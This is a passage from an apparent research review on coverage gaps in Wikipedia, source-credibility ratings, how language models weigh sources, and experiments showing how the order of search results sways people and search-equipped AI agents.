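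The gap has reversed in biology. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of American research universities. Women were significantly less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography* (2026) gives the rates as 9.36% for women and 7.47% for men. Women are 36% of the faculty, but with those rates in the formula above, they would be about 41% of the results from a neutral ranking.

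The women with biographies also had fewer publications and citations than the men, the opposite of what we would expect if women faced a higher bar. Bayer and Czarking0 also review a survey of 1,839 German professors, in which Spagert, İnal and Wolf found that women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have an article on German Wikipedia. They found no difference in other fields. So it is no longer safe to assume that Wikipedia under-covers women in any given profession, even though most of its biographies are about men.

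### Deletion debates

An article may be missing from Wikipedia because nobody wrote it or because editors removed it. On 7 March 2014, someone created an article on the physicist Donna Strickland, and another user flagged it for deletion within six minutes. Strickland had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018. In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) asked how typical her case was.

When an editor nominates an article for deletion, others debate for about a week whether its subject is notable enough, and an administrator carries out the decision. Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated between January 2017 and February 2020. Women's share of all biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25% in that time, but their share of nominations was usually above 25% and reached 41% in April 2017. Editors decided to keep about 25% of the nominated women's biographies and 17% of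 the men's. Tripodi treats each kept biography as a case where the nominator misjudged a notable person as non-notable, and concludes that this happens to women more often.

One weakness is that the comparison uses all existing biographies, regardless of age. Editors tend to challenge articles when they are new, and women's share of all biographies had risen, so their share of new biographies must have been higher than their share of old ones. Some of the excess could therefore arise because women's biographies were newer on average.

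Huq and Ciampaglia addressed this by following 1,975,779 biographies from the day they were created. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how soon patients relapse, and controlled for the article's creation date and whether its subject was alive. Editors nominated women's biographies for deletion at a rate 26% higher than men's. They then deleted 45.9% of the nominated biographies of women and 52.4% of those of men. This better test therefore supports Tripodi's main finding. But Huq and Ciampaglia did not control for the subject's profession or for how well the article cited its sources, so they can't rule out that nominators were reacting to thinner articles.

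Deletion debates have a small direct effect on coverage. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, they led to the deletion of about 2.4% of women's biographies and 2.0% of men's, which lowers women's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Venus likewise found that the gender gap among economists came from articles nobody created, not from deletions. The indirect effect may be larger. Defending articles took time that the volunteers Tripodi interviewed could have spent writing new ones, and some avoided the debates because they found them hostile. Huq and Ciampaglia's figures also leave out faster forms of deletion, such as the one that removed the article on Strickland.

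Wikipedia editors sometimes merge a biography into another article, or redirect readers there, instead of deleting it. When they did this to a woman's biography, the other article was a man's biography about 20% of the time, but when they did it to a man's, the other article was a woman's biography less than 2% of the time. An agent that looks up one of these women may learn about her only from an article about someone else.

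### Comparing similar biographies

Coverage can also be uneven among people who have articles. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) measured this by matching each woman with a similar man. Comparing the average man with the average woman on Wikipedia works poorly because so many of the men are athletes.

The researchers began with 444,045 biographies of living people. They represented each one as a vector with an entry for every category that editors attach to articles, such as "American short story writers". They gave rare categories more weight, because sharing a common one like "Living people" is weak evidence of similarity. For each woman, they picked the man whose vector was closest by cosine similarity, the same measure that Web IQ applies to text. They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828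 pairs.

The women's articles averaged 669 words, compared with 792 for the men's. The women also had articles in fewer languages, an average of 5.4 compared with 6.1. Their articles were about 18 months younger and had fewer edits, so some of the difference may disappear as editors add to them.

Matching can also reverse a result. Articles about Asian Americans were longer than those about other Americans before matching (738 words against 711) but shorter after it (792 against 854). A large apparent advantage in length for articles about African Americans disappeared after matching. The method relies on categories that Wikipedia's editors chose, which limits what it can detect, and it doesn't cover people without an article. An agent that retrieves the articles on both people in a matched pair would have less to read about one of them.

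### Places and languages

Many Wikipedia articles include the coordinates of the place they describe, so researchers can count them by country. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) describes work by Graham and colleagues, who found that these geotagged articles concentrate in a few countries. Population, broadband connections and the number of edits from each country explained much of the pattern. Redi and colleagues report a strong skew towards the United States and Western Europe, and towards cities within countries. A country can have few articles per square kilometre but many per inhabitant, so whether it looks neglected can depend on which measure researchers use.

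Lists of events provide a clearer baseline. Rossling, cited in the same paper on disasters, compared Wikipedia with the Global Terrorism Database for 2015 and found that it covered about 78% of attacks in Western countries and 28% of those elsewhere. If one attack in ten took place in the West, Western attacks would make up 24% of those Wikipedia covered. An agent that used a neutral ranking of these articles to judge where terrorism is common would greatly overestimate the West's share. Part of the gap in coverage may reflect differences in how deadly the attacks were, which these percentages don't take into account.

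Ranking articles by popularity can widen a geographic gap in coverage. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) compares Wikipedia's "vital articles", lists that editors compile by hand, with lists of the same size ranked by page views, edits or links. On the longer ranked lists, countries in the Global South accounted for 16% to 19% of the articles about a particular region under all three measures. On two of the shorter lists, ranking by page views cut their share to about 10%. The Global South was better represented in the editors' lists than in any of the automatic rankings.

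Comparing language editions shows whether someone has already written about a subject. In 2014 data, Wagner and colleagues found that women's share of biographies ranged from 13.2% in the German edition to 22.6% in the Korean one. Field and colleagues compared 912 African Americans with matched people, all of whom had articles in both English and Spanish. The Spanish articles about the African Americans were about 20% shorter than those about their matches, but the English ones were not. The material existed in English, so a lack of information can't explain the shorter Spanish articles. An agent that searches only in the user's language could miss the English material.

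Comparing Wikipedia's language editions cannot reveal a gap that all of them share. Rollin and Lages ranked the articles on 237 philosophers by their links in nine editions, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. According to the abstract, which Bayer and Czarking0 reprint, the rankings differed considerably between languages, but Western philosophers were over-represented among the most influential.

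### Who edits, and what they can cite

Most Wikipedia editors are men, 85% to 90% in the studies reviewed by *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia*. People tend to write about what they know, and Graham and colleagues' result suggests that this applies to places too. Venus offers direct evidence that coverage depends on who edits. Editors with no link to gender-equality projects favoured male economists in the 2000s and have favoured neither sex since 2011, while editors who belong to such projects favoured women. In biology, members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women that appeared after 2015.

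The other main cause is the notability rule. To have an article, a person must normally have received significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. The rule doesn't mention gender or nationality, but it carries any gaps in the coverage of newspapers, books and journals over to Wikipedia. In the worked example, suppose the press has covered 90% of the deserving men and 60% of the deserving women, and editors write about everyone the press has covered. Wikipedia would have the same 54 men and 24 women, even though no editor treated anyone unfairly.

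Published sources are themselves far from balanced in their coverage of women and men. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* sorted about 190,000 biographical articles published in scholarly journals from 1945 to 2014. Women were the subject of fewer than 10% at the start and about 20% from the 1970s onwards. The later share is close to women's share of biographies on Wikipedia today, though the match may be a coincidence, since journals and Wikipedia cover different kinds of people.

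Language and access further limit which sources editors can use. Redi and colleagues point out that editors can cite only what they can find and read, and that censorship in a country can remove the sources an article would need. Tripodi watched volunteers work around limited access at an event where a library had gathered books and archive material on 22 women scientists who had no Wikipedia article. The newcomers had hoped to add hundreds of women to Wikipedia, but found that writing part of one article took a whole day.

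Editors' choice of sources also affects the articles that Wikipedia does have. Researchers can measure an article's political lean or reliability by averaging the ratings of the websites it cites, as auditors do with search results. As a baseline, they would need the ratings of all the usable sources on the same subject, including those the editors passed over, because a low average could mean only that few good sources exist. The topics of the cited sources can also be skewed. Afshar and colleagues (2026), which Bayer and Czarking0 also list, found that readers of biomedical articles concentrate on subjects close to human health, while editors disproportionately cite basic research such as molecular biology.

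### Whether an encyclopedia should reflect its sources

Many Wikipedians would say that these gaps are mostly not Wikipedia's fault. An encyclopedia summarises what others have published, and its volunteers can't check the details of a life that nobody has documented. Relaxing that rule would let in self-promotion and errors along with neglected scientists. Bayer and Czarking0 make a milder version of this point when they warn that a gap in coverage doesn't prove that editors biased the coverage.

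Historians of women reply that the standard is not neutral. According to an essay in boundary 2 (2018), writers considered women unworthy of attention for most of written history, so a rule that requires past coverage repeats their judgment. This is true, but it doesn't help an editor decide what to do about a woman who left no record. Wagner and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule for women who are notable locally, which would fill some gaps but produce articles that are harder to verify.

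The better reply is that editors have not reflected their sources very accurately. Lois K. Alexander Lane founded two museums of Black fashion and had an obituary in *The Washington Post*. Tripodi found that an editor removed a new article on Lane from the main encyclopedia as not yet notable, although it linked to seven credible sources. The reversal in biology is evidence of the same problem on a larger scale. Within a decade, volunteers found enough material to write scores of new biographies of women without any exemption from the notability rule, so much of the earlier gap came from which sources editors bothered to look for. A defender of the rule could answer that biology has now overcorrected, since women in the field get articles with thinner publication records than men do.

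Wikipedia also influences the sources it is supposed to reflect. Venus used the gradual introduction of a translation tool across language editions to isolate the effect of having a page, and found that a page brought a researcher about two extra news mentions a year. Those mentions can count as evidence of notability, so someone who gets an article early finds it easier to keep one. Gaps in press coverage and in Wikipedia can therefore help sustain each other.

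A gap in Wikipedia's coverage has the same effect on an agent's answer whether the press or the editors caused it, but the cause affects the remedy. An agent that searches the wider web may find good sources that editors overlooked, but it will find nothing if nobody published any.

### How often Wikipedia appears in search results

These gaps matter more because search engines have long favoured Wikipedia. In *Ranking of Wikipedia articles in search engines revisited* (2011), Lewandowski and Spree found that every engine they tested displayed it prominently. They also had people rate the results without regard to which site they came from, and Wikipedia's scored higher than the rest. Its high position was therefore probably deserved. Since this gives engines and readers good reason to rely on the articles Wikipedia has, the ones it lacks are more of a problem.

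McMahon and colleagues (2017) tested how much Google depends on Wikipedia. According to *TWikiL* (2022), they gave people a browser extension that stripped Google's results of Wikipedia links, the information boxes that draw on Wikipedia, or both. This made Google a worse search engine for many queries. The experiment also showed that Google sent Wikipedia many of its readers, and *Web2Wiki* (2025) reports that most of Wikipedia's traffic still comes from search engines.

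Vincent and Hecht (2020) give the fullest count of how often Wikipedia appears in search results, in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links to the Success of Search Engines*. They ran queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, simulating both desktop computers and phones, and recorded where each link appeared on the page. Wikipedia was on 67% to 84% of result pages for common and trending queries, often where users could see it without scrolling. It appeared less often for medical queries and less prominently on phones.

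Those percentages count results pages with at least one Wikipedia link, so they measure how often a reader could encounter Wikipedia, not how much of what they read comes from it. They also predate Google's AI Overviews. Many of the counted links were in the information panels beside the main list of results, so an agent that receives only the list may see less of Wikipedia than a person does. But developers can also give an agent more access to Wikipedia, as OpenAI appears to have done with the separate Wikipedia index that Rudzki identified behind ChatGPT.

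## How people and language models judge whether a source is credible

A person or language model reading search results has to decide which pages to believe. Psychologists studied how people judge whether a source is credible long before the web existed, and some of the shortcuts they found also appear in language models.

### How people judge sources

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss had students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. More students adopted an article's view when they trusted its source, although they learned the facts equally well either way. Four weeks later, the difference in opinion had largely disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought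 that the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

People also treat a high search rank as a sign of quality. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google and secretly reversed the order of the results for some of them. Those students still tended to choose links near the top, even though the snippets there were less relevant. Trusting the order saves time and usually works, because Google normally puts better pages first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research by Metzger and Flanagin, who attribute such shortcuts to the effort of evaluating every source properly.

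Professional fact-checkers, by contrast, judge an unfamiliar website by what other sources say about it. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Most students judged the College's page more reliable, and many historians thought both pages were sound. Both groups had mostly stayed on the pages and studied their layout, references and tone. The fact-checkers quickly left the pages to look up the two organisations, and all of them chose the Academy.

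Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The sample was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living. They succeeded because an organisation has much less control over what others write about it than over how its own website looks. The method works only if others have written about the organisation, which is true of a national medical body but often not of a small local one.

### What source ratings measure

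Source ratings do some of this checking in advance by scoring a whole website for reliability or political leaning. Several of the search audits used them.

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion are worth 12.5 points each, and avoiding deceptive headlines is worth 10. The other 25 points are for disclosing information about owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard considers sites that score below 60 unreliable.

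The weights can produce odd results. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site that publishes falsehoods will often also fail to correct them, which would lower its score to 47.5. A careful small site could lose 12.5 points for publishing no corrections, because analysts look for at least one a year. An advocacy group that is open about its mission can get full points for separating news from opinion, so a motoring association could score well while publishing only the evidence against car bans.

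Media Bias/Fact Check rates sites separately for factual reporting and political bias. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes how both ratings are weighted. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the factual rating, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. The bias score runs from −10 for the extreme left to +10 for the extreme right, and 70% of it depends on a site's positions on economic policy and social values. Because one-sidedness counts towards the factual rating, a strong slant can lower that rating slightly even if every statement on the site is accurate.

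To find out how far raters agree, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. These are some of their examples, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Website | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
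|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three raters put the large newspapers above Breitbart, but the left-wing site Common Dreams ranks well above Breitbart on two of the scales and below it on the third. The raters also use their scales differently. NewsGuard's threshold of 0.60 would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the fact-checkers' list contained more bad sites. The amount of misinformation that a study finds in a search engine's results can therefore depend on which rater it uses.

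Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one list of 11,520 sites, which many later studies use. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated about 28% of the sites and the fact-checkers had rated only 60, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically. Combining ratings reduces any bias peculiar to one rater but, as the researchers acknowledge, preserves any bias that all the raters share. A score for a whole site also hides differences between its articles, such as an accurate Associated Press report on a site with a low score.

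### The dispute over political slant

Critics on the American right say that NewsGuard's ratings are biased in favour of traditional newspapers and against conservative outlets, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative project. NewsGuard denies this. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly takes NewsGuard's side, describes action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against the company and NewsGuard's lawsuit in response. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, appeal judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm from an FTC investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry.

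Sites that Republicans share more get lower ratings on average. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compared Lin and colleagues' quality scores with Robertson and colleagues' audience scores, which are higher for sites popular with Republicans, and found a correlation of −0.35. Audience lean would account for about 12% of the variation in quality scores. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the same correlation would appear if the raters were unfair to conservative sites or if those sites published more falsehoods. The raters also mark down left-wing sites. In the combined list, Daily Kos scores 0.41, below the conservative Daily Caller at 0.47. A better test would have the raters judge individual articles without knowing who published them.

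### Most of the web has no rating

Aral and colleagues ran more than 11,000 queries through Google and simulated searches from 243 countries. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings covered only 20.8% of the domains in the ordinary results and 18.7% of those cited in Google's AI Overviews.

Ratings cover news sites much better than other sites. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Lin and colleagues' list had ratings for 71.5% of the news domains that AI search systems cited, and these domains received 80.8% of the news citations. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), the same list covered only 40.9% of the British and American outlets in Google's results, but the rated outlets supplied 71.6% of the results. Most of the Brazilian outlets had no rating. NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that its ratings cover publishers that account for more than 95% of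 online engagement with news.

These figures are compatible because people get most of their news from a fairly small number of outlets, while an ordinary search also returns pages from hospitals, councils, shops and forums. NewsGuard does not score platforms that mainly host users' posts. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models find information, uses Media Bias/Fact Check but warns that this service covers only Western sources and needs replacing in tests in other languages.

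When four-fifths of the sites have no rating, averages based on the rest can be very misleading. Suppose a search returns pages from 100 sites, of which 20 have ratings, and 18 of those 20 are reliable. The true share of reliable sites could be anything from 18%, if none of the other 80 is reliable, to 98%, if all of them are. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews draw on more low-credibility sources than ordinary results do, but this finding applies only to the fifth of sites that have ratings.

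Developers who build ratings into an agent have to decide how it should treat unrated sites. The fact-checking system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) checks Media Bias/Fact Check first and, if it finds no rating there, gives extra credit to .edu, .gov and .org addresses. Anyone can register a .org address, and both of the paediatricians' organisations in Wineburg and McGrew's test have one, so this rule could not have told them apart.

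### What persuades a language model

Early experiments suggested that the signs of reliability people look for had little effect on models' judgments. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", asked it the question, and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with. They compared each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, showing each pair in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

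Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially, although such a line adds no evidence. They concluded that the models relied too much on relevance.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and the first Claude Instant, are old. The experiment also left out web addresses and publication dates, so it could not test whether the models considered who had published a paragraph. It showed that they ignored the style of reliable writing, which is easy to fake.

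Later experiments restored the sources' names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but named different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently chose some outlets over others and ranked them similarly to one another, while smaller models showed weaker preferences. In these studies, a model "prefers" a source if it chooses that source more often than it would if the name made no difference.

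The researchers then used real stories about 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, the model saw a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article and picked one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist articles, and hiding the outlets' names changed the balance substantially. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names, so models picked an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Part of the apparent political preference for certain content is therefore a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

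An agent that can't verify a story has good reason to consider the publisher's record, so a preference for well-regarded outlets isn't necessarily a fault. The models also took the subject into account to some extent. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was attached to medical papers and only 19% of the time when it was attached to papers on computer vision. But a name can outweigh the content, and it is easy to use another outlet's name. Models can also fail to recognize a source they would otherwise trust. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle on X.

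Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed real reputations altogether. They took fictional people, places and products from an existing dataset, altered one fact about each, such as a date of birth, and gave 13 open-weight models the two conflicting versions as tables. They attributed the tables to equally fictional sources and measured how far this moved the model's answer:

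SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. If P(A) is 50% without sources and 70% when a government office backs A and a social media user backs B, the source preference (SP) is 20 percentage points. Overall, the models favoured government offices most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Khan and colleagues found less consistency, as some of the models they tested preferred sources with fewer followers.

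The ordering is a sensible first guess, but a fixed ranking of source types would often be wrong. Schuster and colleagues cite the 1951 submarine article, where Oppenheimer, an individual, was more credible than the newspaper *Pravda*.

A more worrying finding is that all 13 models switched from the government's table to a social media user's when the user's table appeared twice, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. The repetition shifted source preference by about 30 points on average. One copy from each of two users shifted it by about 34 points, but listing both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6. So the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. Similarly, people are more likely to think a statement is true after hearing it again.

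The effect of repetition matters for agents because web searches often return several copies of one press release or agency report. Asking the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Additional training worked better and, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition in one small model by 78% to 79%. However, the models in the main experiments had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step. An agent that can reason about its sources may notice that two passages are identical.

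A passage's date also affects how language models rank it. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then added false publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. Passages with newer dates moved up in every model's ranking. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries, and the larger models generally shifted less.

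These shifts are small compared with the 90 years that complete deference to the dates would have produced. Some of the effect may not come from a preference for newer dates, because the top ten began with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made them look newer. In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages, dated the one the model had chosen 1980 and the other 2025, and found that up to 25% of choices reversed on average. Preferring newer pages is often right, as when a city has published a later evaluation of its car ban, but a site owner can change the date on a page without changing anything else.

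Evidence on format is more limited. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) tested small models and found that they were more likely to choose longer snippets, and that whether they chose a snippet depended on the others shown with it.

A developer can't find these preferences just by asking the model. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the paragraphs a model called convincing and the ones its answers agreed with. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences significantly contradicted their actual ones in 38 of 195 cases. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), GPT-4o answered more accurately when its sources were more credible, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers did not reliably reflect that credibility.

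All the models in these experiments are older or much smaller than those in today's leading agents. The preference for familiar outlets grew with model size, so it may well be strong in current agents. The preference for recent dates mostly shrank as models got larger. Current models still need to be tested for both preferences.

### When a second look corrects the search engine

Search engines favour pages that match the query, have many links and look fresh. An agent that then judges a page credible because it is highly ranked, relevant, well known or recent counts much the same signals twice. This gives it no further evidence about whether the page is right, and little protection from the search engine's biases.

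Lateral reading could give an agent new information, and an agent can do it faster than a person. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes a second retrieval step that collects evidence about a source's reliability and passes it to the model with the original page. This goes further than the usual advice to compare sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on an artificial internet, prompts them to be sceptical and cross-reference several sources where possible. An agent could follow that advice by finding three pages that agree about car bans, without checking who paid for the pages.

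How much a check helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an agent thinks a motoring association's report is as likely to be sound as not, and each outside reviewer judges such reports correctly 80% of the time. If three independent reviewers approve it, the probability that it is sound rises to

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

If two of the reviewers copied the first, the agent has only one judgment, and the probability is 80%. An agent that treats the three reviews as independent will be far too confident. The user may not notice, because the same assistant can make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out.

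The second search usually goes through the same engine as the first, so it has the same gaps. It might still expose a well-known lobby group, because newspapers and Wikipedia have written about it, but a search for opinions of a small town's traffic department will probably find nothing. If the agent distrusts sources it finds nothing about, it will penalize those that search indexes and Wikipedia already tend to miss.

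## Experiments that change the order of search results

An audit can show that a search engine lists one side of an argument first, but not whether the order changes what a reader concludes. To test that, researchers give readers the same pages in different orders and compare their conclusions. They have done this with both people and AI agents, and the results for agents range from no effect to a very large one.

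The order of search results can influence someone's conclusion by changing which pages they open or how much weight they give to the pages they have read. Reading more pages should fix the first problem but not the second.

### Rankings and people without firm opinions

When Epstein and Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate in an election, the voters tended to move towards that candidate. The researchers called this the search engine manipulation effect. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, cite other experiments that found the same effect in searches about medical treatments and vaccination, and note that it can occur after a single search session and without the searcher noticing.

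Those experiments couldn't show that order was responsible, because the favoured side had both the top places and most of the results on the first page. If eight of ten results support zoos, readers may come to favour zoos because the supportive pages came first or because they read more of them.

Draws and colleagues tested the effect of order by showing 364 people ten search results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Participants had at most a mild opinion on their question. Some saw the two sides thoroughly mixed, some saw all five results from one side first, and a third group saw something in between. After at least two minutes with the results, 70% of participants had changed their position on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the orderings. A Bayesian analysis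 favoured no effect of order by a factor of about 8.6.

This null result is weaker than it looks because the main test measured how far each person's opinion moved but not in which direction. A one-sided order could have made scattered opinion changes all go the same way without altering their average size. In an unplanned comparison that did account for direction, the researchers found signs of an effect in the most one-sided lists. People moved 0.50 points towards the supporting side when it came first, and 0.17 points away from it when the opposing side came first.

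The pages people opened could explain that difference. Supporting pages made up 74% of the pages they opened in the first case and 32% in the second. Across the study, people tended to move towards the side they had read more of. Order made no detectable difference among the 77 participants who read equally from both sides, although a moderate effect could go undetected in a group that small.

Order therefore seems to affect people mainly by changing which results they open. This fits the eye-tracking study in which students kept choosing the top links after researchers secretly reversed the list. If so, measures of ranking bias that give the first result many times the weight of the last exaggerate the effect on anyone who reads the whole page.

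### Swapping two documents on an agent's first page

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) ran a similar test on agents built from ten models. To keep the models from relying on what they learned in training, the researchers generated small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. One question asks who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, two name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant.

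The agent's first search always returned the same three documents, one supporting the right name, one supporting the wrong name and one neutral. The two versions of each trial differed only in whether the right or the wrong document came first. The agent saw titles and nine-word snippets, and could then open documents or search again. Each search or opened document used one of its three tool calls. Xiao and Yu ran each model on 200 worlds in both orders and measured how much more often it gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first.

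For comparison, they took away the search tool and put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt, again with either a right or a wrong one first. The first two columns of figures give the increase in wrong answers, in percentage points, when the wrong document came first. The last two cover only the searches in which the wrong document came first.

| Model | Increase when searching | Increase with all evidence in the prompt | Trials in which the agent opened a correcting document | Wrong answers after opening it |
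|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 175 of 199 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 190 of 200 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 165 of 200 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58 of 200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 198 of 200 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 193 of 200 | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 159 of 200 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 192 of 200 | 4% |
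| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% |

All nine of these models gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had an estimated effect of 9.6 points, but it left so many answers empty that the true effect could be negative.

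The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 5 opened a document that gave the right name in only 58 of the 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but did in 43% of the other 142. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next opened such a document more often, but gave the wrong answer every time they didn't open one. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 opened one in more than 90% of trials and still gave the wrong answer in about two-thirds of those. Unlike the people in Draws and colleagues' study, these two models seem to have given what they read different weight depending on the order of the search results.

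These comparisons are only descriptive, because the agents decided when to open a document, and the trials in which they did may have differed in other ways. Agents also saw a snippet of the documents they didn't open. The snippet often broke off after the first name of the person it credited, so an agent could guess what the rest would say.

A more basic reason for caution is that the evidence in these worlds was almost evenly split. Three documents supported the right name and two supported the wrong one, and the texts offered few other clues. When Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of opposing texts without the question, it told them apart 59% of the time, little better than guessing. An agent that searched once and opened two opposing documents had used all three of its calls and had one document for each name, so favouring the first was a way to break the tie. With all five documents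 in the prompt, a model could count three against two, which may largely explain why the effect disappeared.

Several models often declined to choose, which is a reasonable response to a tie. GLM-5 declined in 89% of the search trials, which helps explain why its order effect is the smallest in the table. Even when given all the evidence, it declined in about two-thirds of trials. It gave the right answer in only 60 of 200 trials when a wrong document came first and 73 of 200 when a right one did, so a small order effect doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment.

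Early results can also set the direction of a longer search. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier searches along an unproductive line of inquiry, and compared this with a record of ten neutral searches of the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line in 87% of trials after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven other models also switched less often after the unproductive record, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. MiniMax M2.5, which the order of documents had affected most, showed no change, so a model susceptible to one kind of early influence isn't necessarily susceptible to the other.

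In another version, the agents did the early work themselves, and the first five searches returned mostly dead-end pages. Many agents answered before making a sixth search, which would have returned normal results. Opus 5 made a sixth search in nearly all its trials, Haiku 4.5 in 39% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Most of the agents that made it then found the productive line of inquiry, so the main danger was stopping too early.

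### Telling agents to look for opposing evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to look for opposing evidence. Xiao and Yu tested this in a separate experiment from the one that swapped documents. In it, the user suggested a wrong answer, with words such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Each world held three documents for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and the agent had eight tool calls.

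The suggestion reduced the accuracy of six of the nine models with usable results. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell 43.5 points, largely because of how it searched. It put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing, and the search tool worked by matching words. At least one opposing document appeared in its results in about 21% of trials, down from 76%. Amani and colleagues found that web-browsing agents take most of the words in their first queries from the conversation, so the same thing could happen with a real search engine.

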